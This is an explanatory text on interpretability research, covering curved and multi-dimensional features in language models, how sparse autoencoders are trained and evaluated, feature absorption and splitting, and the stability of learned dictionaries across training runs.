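Days of the week repeat in a cycle, which a single direction represents badly. If Monday to Sunday lie in order along a line, Sunday and Monday end up furthest apart. Engels and colleagues therefore allow each feature to have several dimensions:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each *fᵢ* is now a short list of numbers, and the matrix *Vᵢ* places it in its own small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. The features still add together, so this remains a linear representation in Olah's sense.

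Each *fᵢ* must also be irreducible, as defined earlier. Real data may not split exactly into independent parts or parts that never occur together, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to each kind of split. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits inside a thin straight band. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, because its coordinates depend on each other at every rotation and no thin band contains most of its points.

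They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks that researchers most often use to learn a dictionary. A dictionary tends to cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped the latents for GPT-2 by similarity into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster. The clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and the points in each formed a circle in the right order. The points usually varied most along a separate direction, for intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone. This fits the requirement that a weaker feature be a shorter copy of the same vector.

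To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it has the circles, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

The interventions on Mistral and Llama had three steps:

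1. Fit a linear probe that sends day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), with 12 in place of 7 for months.
2. Move the activation vector for "Monday" to the point of another day.
3. Replace the rest of that vector with its average over all the questions, so that only the circle still carries the day.

In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation vector. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the model's answer followed the point's angle. The plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder, without using these questions, worked nearly as well as the fitted probe at layer 8 and far better at layer 6.

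Seven points on a circle could still be seven one-dimensional features that never occur together. Olah suggests testing whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favour one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral, using phrases for early and late times of day, such as "very late on Monday". The vectors for late phrases shifted towards the next day, and those for early phrases towards the previous one.

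They found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Work from 2026 suggests that they are fairly common, though not the rule. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that most structure in one layer of Qwen 3.5 has few dimensions, with a long tail of more complicated shapes, and that dominant concepts are often approximately linear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves for colours and temperatures changed the models' descriptions smoothly. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a map of the night sky from the residual streams of models with around 100 billion parameters, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. They consider this the first known irreducible feature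 that is both curved and higher-dimensional.

### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed account of how a model uses a curved representation is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is full. Much text on the internet has a fixed line width, so a model has to detect this to predict such text. It receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their length in characters. The researchers used prose that they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

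Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activation vectors for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count with an *R²* of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

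A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors have similar lengths. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart to resist noise, and the vectors for high counts would be much larger than those for low ones.

The bending also lets attention heads compare the count with the line width. The query vector at the current position encodes the count on one curve, and the key vector at an earlier line break encodes the width on another. The weights of certain heads rotate one curve against the other so that count *i* lines up with a width slightly larger than *i*. Such a head attends strongly to the line break only when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. With one-dimensional representations, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and their product would keep growing with the count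 instead of peaking when the line is nearly full.

A single head of this kind is ambiguous, and one of them produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given a random case where the line broke and a random one where it did not, it ranked the first higher 91% of the time.

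The count also comes from several heads. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. Five of these heads together predict the count with an *R²* of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

This account led to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

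*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up on open models and finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### The curve or its tiles

Gurnee and colleagues discovered the curve after first finding ten latents of a learned dictionary, each active over a range of character counts. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. For most counts, two or three latents are active, and their weighted sum reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The same stored vectors can therefore be described well either as ten features, each with a direction, or as a single curved feature.

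One can defend one-dimensional features by arguing that the tiles are the real units and the curve is only the pattern in which they activate together. If so, different dictionaries should find the same tiles. Dictionaries of different sizes did find tiles with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the division is in some sense canonical. Three latents were exceptions, since they covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but were most active at different line widths.

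The case for the curve rests on how the attention heads compare count with width. One matrix rotates the whole curve at once, which explains the comparison for every count and every width. Described with tiles, the same operation is a table of weights between each count tile and each width tile. The table is correct, but it doesn't show that all its entries follow from one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". In Anthropic's earlier note, Olah had pointed out that every point on such a curve defines its own direction, and that none of these directions is privileged. If each one counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many, and describing features as directions would no longer explain much about how the network divides up its information.

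The curve is the better candidate for a unit in this step of the computation, because the weights act on all of it in the same way. But a tile describes the input well for a later neuron that responds only to counts near 40, because that neuron depends on one direction and not on the rest of the curve. Curves are also harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues could trace this one because they knew which number to vary, and their first attempts, with probes alone, failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had no such number for the parts of the computation that deal with the meaning of words, and relied on latents throughout those parts.

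## What sparse dictionary learning counts as a good feature

The latents that led Gurnee and colleagues to the character-counting curve came from sparse dictionary learning, the most common way to look for features without knowing in advance what they stand for. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a researcher who has only the activation vectors can look for a set of directions such that each vector can be rebuilt from just a few of the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggests that this may recover the network's features. In *Decomposing Activations into Features* (2023), Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek considered it the best idea in the literature for layers with many features.

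In practice, sparse dictionary learning defines a feature as whatever lets us rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. This definition doesn't refer to human concepts or later layers, so we can apply it to any layer of any network.

### From activation vector to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each latent, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *x̂* of the original vector:

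z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned constant vector *b* from its input and passes the result through one layer of ReLU units. Each latent has its own row of *W* and entry of *c*. Column *i* of *D* is the direction of latent *i*. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's strength, sums the results, and adds *b* back.

For the coloured-shapes layer, suppose *b* and *c* are zero and the four rows of *W* are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 1), so the dot products are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the strengths are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the columns of *D* are the same four vectors, the decoder returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

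Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of all *n* latents times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers actually want to keep the number of active latents, written L0, small. But Barez and colleagues explain that a small change in a strength almost never changes this count, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. Researchers also hold every column of *D* at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling the columns, without reducing the number of active latents.

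The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. If a latent should have strength *s*, the strength *z* that minimizes the loss (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z* is *s* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked for this by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and recalculating the best strengths. In SAEs trained with the penalty, the recalculated strengths were higher on average.

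Their preferred variant, TopK, has no penalty, so its loss is only the reconstruction error. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher fix the number of active latents directly. Recalculating the strengths in TopK SAEs did not raise them overall. BatchTopK, another variant, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

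Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations over 40 billion tokens. Large SAEs tend to accumulate dead latents, which never activate. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 SAE.

An encoder this simple can't always find the best strengths for a given set of directions, and slower search algorithms would do better. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose the SAE's simple encoder partly because it works much like an MLP layer, whereas a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access.

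Some evidence suggests that the method works when its assumptions hold. Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sharkey and others made artificial activation vectors, each the sum of a few random directions. An SAE trained only on these vectors recovered the directions closely if the researchers chose suitable values for λ and the number of latents. In a real network, the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't choose these values by comparing the SAE's results with them.

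### Why sparsity favours whole objects

The coloured shapes show how the objective can select the wrong features. We can compare the dictionary of properties above with a dictionary of whole objects, whose four latents point at the corners of the square, keeping *b* at zero.

| Dictionary | How it rebuilds a red square | Active latents | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
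| Objects | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have four latents and rebuild all four objects exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. The dictionary of objects is sparser by both measures. The encoder can also compute the object latents, using ReLU units like the earlier ones that each responded to a single object.

Chughtai and Bushnaq of Apollo Research made this argument with the same four objects. Smith of Google DeepMind made it with three colours and three shapes, where a wide dictionary could learn nine objects instead of six properties. If later layers read colour and shape separately, each object latent combines two features that the network uses. The argument is about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training does not always find that dictionary.

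The two dictionaries perform differently on new inputs. Suppose the training data contain no red circles. The property dictionary has learned red from red squares and circle from blue circles, so it reconstructs a red circle exactly as (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1). The object dictionary has latents only for the other three objects. Two of these latents are at right angles to (1, −1), and the third points the opposite way. Since strengths can't be negative, the object dictionary's best reconstruction of the red circle is the zero vector.

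The SAE could avoid this by setting the constant vector *b* to the vector for the blue square. It would then need only two latents, one for "red instead of blue" and one for "circle instead of square", and adding both would give the red circle. But in a language model, most groups of features are absent from most inputs, and the SAE would have to cancel such a *b* whenever its group was absent.

With more attributes, the gap grows quickly. Let each object have *k* attributes with *m* possible values, and let each value contribute a vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors for the other attributes. A dictionary of values has *mk* latents, of which *k* are active, with a total strength of *k*. A dictionary of objects has *mᵏ* latents, of which one is active, with a strength of √*k*. There are also dictionaries in between, whose latents stand for combinations of some of the attributes.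 With four attributes of ten values each:

| Each latent stands for | Latents | Active latents | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| A pair of values | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| A whole object | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

The number of latents therefore affects what they represent. An SAE with 40 latents has too few to represent the pairs, but one with 200 can make its code sparser by learning them. The example with two colours and two shapes is unusual because both dictionaries are the same size, so limiting the number of latents would not favour either one. In the larger example, the 40 values are enough to rebuild all 10,000 objects, including any that never occurred in training.

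### One latent for every data point

The extreme case is a dictionary with one latent for every activation vector in the data, pointing in that vector's direction. Its reconstruction error is zero, and it uses one latent at a time. Its total strength is also as low as possible when *b* is zero. Latents of length 1 can add up to *x* only if their strengths total at least ‖*x*‖, and the total equals ‖*x*‖ only if every active latent points along *x*. No other dictionary can have a lower loss on these data, even though this one only lists them.

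Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, which can reconstruct anything but reveals no structure. They conclude that improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not always make an SAE better.

Real SAEs are far from this limit. The GPT-4 dictionary had about 2,500 training tokens for each latent, so it could not have given each token its own latent. But adding a latent for a common combination of features can still lower the loss, even if the network never uses that combination as a unit.

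### Counting bits instead of active latents

One proposed remedy is to take the dictionary's size into account as well. In May 2023, a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", measured by the information needed to record both the feature strengths and the dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) develops a version for SAEs. It imagines a sender who transmits the decoder once, and then the active latents and their strengths for each activation vector. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that gives the shortest description in bits.

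If recording a strength takes *B* bits and naming one of *n* latents takes log₂ *n* bits, the cost per vector is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ n)

A larger dictionary may reduce the number of active latents but increases the number of bits needed to describe each one. In one GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 are active on average. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to identify it, so describing an activation takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation vector's 768 coordinates directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although this comparison favours the SAE, which captures only 93% of the variance.

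Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits to describe an activation vector. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs. But a lookup table only has to cover the texts in the data. With a billion activation vectors, naming one takes 30 bits, and adding the same 7 bits gives 37. The table's decoder, however, needs a new vector of 5,376 bits for every data point, which makes up most of the table's description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because a dictionary of fixed size adds almost nothing per vector once there are enough data, but a dictionary that grows with the data keeps adding bits for each new vector.

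The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same error on test images. The shortest description came from an SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. Latents in sparser, wider SAEs looked like whole digits, and those in denser, narrower ones looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the latents by eye, and a language model's features are harder to recognise than pen strokes.

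Description length can also reject a combination that sparsity would accept. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, and we record separately for each latent whether it is active. The cost of a latent that is active with probability *p* is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose features A and B each occur 10% of the time. With one latent for each feature, encoding which latents are active takes 2*H*(0.1), or 0.94 bits. Using separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" always reduces the average number of active latents. If A and B are independent, however, the encoding grows slightly, to 0.95 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, it shrinks to 0.69 bits. A separate latent for the combination therefore shortens the encoding only when the combination is common enough.

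The result for the coloured shapes depends on the code. Suppose the four objects are equally common. The strengths of active latents never vary, so we only need to record which latents are active:

| Code | Properties | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Name each active latent | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Record separately whether each latent is active | 4 bits | 3.25 bits |
| Ideal code | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the simplest code, naming one of four latents takes 2 bits, and describing an object with the property dictionary means naming two. In the separate code, each property latent is active half the time and takes 1 bit, while each object latent is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits. Both codes waste bits on the properties because they ignore that a red object can't also be blue. An ideal code accounts for this and uses 1 bit for colour and 1 bit for shape. It also uses 2 bits with the object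 dictionary, because no code can describe four equally likely possibilities in fewer bits on average.

Chughtai and Bushnaq expected describing the data by objects to be shorter as well as sparser than describing it by attribute values. This is correct for the two simpler codes. With an ideal code, the descriptions differ only in the bits needed for the dictionary, and here those are equal because both dictionaries contain four directions. For objects with four attributes of ten values each, an ideal code uses 13.3 bits either way, but the values need only 40 directions while the objects need 10,000, so describing the data by values is shorter overall.

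Changing *b* can also alter the result. If *b* moves to the blue circle, two latents are enough to represent the properties, one for "red instead of blue" and one for "square instead of circle". The separate code then uses 2 bits, compared with 2.43 for a dictionary of the three remaining objects.

Choosing a code therefore involves assumptions about how features relate to each other. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building some of these relations into the dictionary, for instance by recording whether something is a bird only after recording that it is an animal. They also require that people can understand each latent on its own, because a very short description may be as hard to read as a compressed file.

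### How researchers judge a dictionary

A low loss doesn't guarantee good features, so researchers also judge dictionaries in other ways. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues proposed three criteria for a useful decomposition. First, people should be able to describe when each latent is active, and the description should hold up on varied data. Second, they should be able to describe the latent's effects on later computation, and those effects should be consistent with when it is active. Third, the latents together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. The training objective did not use the effects on later computation, so they could serve as an independent check. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single number to guide their work but found nothing satisfactory. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient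 description.

Researchers now typically report several measures. The standard collection comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs.

**Sparsity and reconstruction.** L0 is the average number of active latents. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. Neither takes account of which parts of the vector matter to the network, so researchers also put *x̂* in place of *x* and let the network continue. If *H* is the network's normal prediction loss, *H\** its loss with the reconstruction and *H₀* its loss when the vector is replaced with zeros, then

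loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

This number can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss from 2 to 12, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.5. The score is 95%, but an increase of 0.5 may be large for a language model. The GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

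In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A description can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly under an earlier version of this test.

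In sparse probing, researchers pick a known concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, choose the few latents most closely related to it, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy means that the concept is concentrated in a few latents.

Some tests change latents and measure the effect on the model's output. The RAVEL test changes some of the latents for a word and checks whether one fact changes while others stay the same. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about its language with "French". Other tests set latents to zero. Gao and colleagues removed latents from GPT-2 one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's next-token scores. By their measure, a typical latent affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. To test whether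 a particular latent represents a concept, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

Applied to the coloured shapes, these measures give different verdicts:

| Measure | Properties | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Variance explained and loss recovered | 100% | 100% |
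| Can people describe each latent? | Yes ("red") | Yes ("red square") |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting "red" | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting "red square" | 75% | 100% |
| Effect of setting an active latent to zero | Removes the colour or the shape | Removes the whole object |

Sparse probing gives higher scores to dictionaries that match the researcher's list of concepts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their version relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. RAVEL likewise requires a list of facts that should change independently. These tests can show that a dictionary separates colour from shape, but researchers have to decide beforehand that the two should be separate.

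Karvonen and colleagues found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once, reconstructed slightly less well than some other SAEs but separated concepts much better. No number of active latents was best on every measure, although 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

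Some of the measures are themselves unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them, partly with artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known directions. Two of the measures set latents to zero and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether this can stop a classifier for one concept, such as profession, from relying on another, such as gender. At its standard setting, it gave 11 of 35 trained SAEs a higher score than a perfect dictionary made from the true directions. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. At its standard setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE's latents matched the true directions. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents,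 as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

Sparse probing did better, and its scores rose as latents matched the true directions more closely. But when the classifier could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit.

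Small improvements remain hard to detect. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design on a real model, three times each with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

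## Whether learned dictionaries find stable units

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can check a dictionary by fitting another and comparing the two. If latents correspond to fixed units of the network, dictionaries that start from different random values should agree, and a larger dictionary should keep the units that a smaller one found. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

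Latents fall short of all three requirements. This may be because networks have no canonical units, because sparse dictionary learning misses them, or because the tests are too weak to show whether it has found them.

### What changes in a larger dictionary

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This is called feature splitting. On its own, it is weak evidence against latents being stable units, because a network could have both general and specific features, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them.

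Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error means the added latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means it duplicates information already there.

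Adding some latents from the larger SAE reduced the smaller SAE's error, while adding others increased it, and cosine similarity largely predicted which. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Compared with the SAE half its size, the SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure". Where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

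Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once, suggesting they might be combinations. To test this, the researchers trained a "meta-SAE" to rebuild each of one dictionary's 49,152 latent directions from about four of 2,304 new ones. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

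However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the Einstein latent is only partly a combination of the meta-SAE's latents. Splitting is also not universal, since most latents in Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries had a match in every larger one.

### Absorption

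A latent can also look like a clean general feature but fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this with the first letters of words, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE, a latent activates on tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for "short" activates instead.

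The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the "starts with S" direction for this word, but the dictionary had assigned it to a different latent.

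This happens because the sparsity objective penalizes active latents. Rebuilding "short" takes two active latents if one represents its S and another represents everything else about the word, but only one if a single latent combines both directions. The latent for red squares is sparser for the same reason, but here no new combination can reveal the mistake, because "short" never occurs without its S.

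Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy experiment with four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. In language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent dominates.

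Matryoshka SAEs address this by changing the objective. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first *m* to reconstruct the activation vector without the others, for several values of *m*:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. The loss pushes general features into the earlier latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 latents and "short" is not. The first 1,000 can then reconstruct the S in "short" only if the "starts with S" latent is active, so turning it off increases the loss. This remedy depends on the order of the latents, so it doesn't help with two features that enter at the same value of *m*.

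The number of active latents can cause similar mixing. If an SAE may use only one latent for each coloured shape, only the dictionary of objects can rebuild a red square, because the dictionary of properties needs two latents, one for red and one for square. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features, and that SAEs with too many also mix them, in other ways. The paper proposed a way to estimate the right number, which worked in toy models and, in language models, agreed with the number that gave the best sparse probing. By this estimate, most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents, so some of the failures in published dictionaries may come from this setting rather than from the method itself.

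### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed that set their starting values. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

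Only 42% of the latents were shared. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each and different seeds shared 30%. The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

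A larger experiment gives a more detailed picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model, the layer and the dictionary size were different and the researchers compared only decoder directions. Most latents either reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the proportions depended on the type of SAE:

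| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. It was more stable than TopK but explained less variance. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were even more stable and explained even less variance. Longer training made TopK more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

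The unstable latents mattered less to the network. They were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for this lower activity, but removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

The unstable latents were not random. Together, those from one run covered nearly the same subspace as those from another, but they divided it differently. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, although the researchers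 don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a language model.

They also pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Reproducible latents are therefore hard to identify from a single run but easier to identify from several.

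Agreement between runs does not show that a latent is correct. If every run learned the four coloured objects, their dictionaries would match perfectly even if the network used colour and shape separately. Absorption could also recur across runs, because the objective rewards it in each one.

### When latents multiply along a curve

If a feature is a curve, there may be no correct number of latents to represent it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model activation vectors as sums of features, each in its own subspace of one or more dimensions. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that additional latents slightly reduced the loss by dividing the circle into smaller pieces.

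The geometry shows why the gain is small but never quite runs out. Place *n* latents at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. With four or more, two neighbouring latents can rebuild any point between them exactly. The total strength is greatest halfway between the two, where it equals

1 / cos(π/n)

This is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so adding latents always lowers the penalty. Splitting in this case reveals no finer features. A common curve could also take up latents that the dictionary might otherwise use for rare features, although the shrinking gain from each added latent limits this.

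Comparing runs with different seeds may not reveal that the latents' positions are arbitrary. Suppose two runs each space eight latents evenly around the circle, but at different angles. Every latent in one run is within 22.5 degrees of a latent in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so all eight would count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7. A natural response is to treat the whole group of latents as the feature, as Engels and colleagues did for the days of the week, but this means giving up the idea that each latent is a feature.

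### Random networks and random directions

The scores used to judge dictionaries should be lower when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored the latents with automated interpretability.

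The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in small models, but the scores overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors, so an SAE can learn latents for individual tokens, and these are easy to describe. In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few.

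When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but many latents still had high description scores. Agreement between seeds is therefore more informative about whether training put a feature into the network, and a good description is not evidence that it did.

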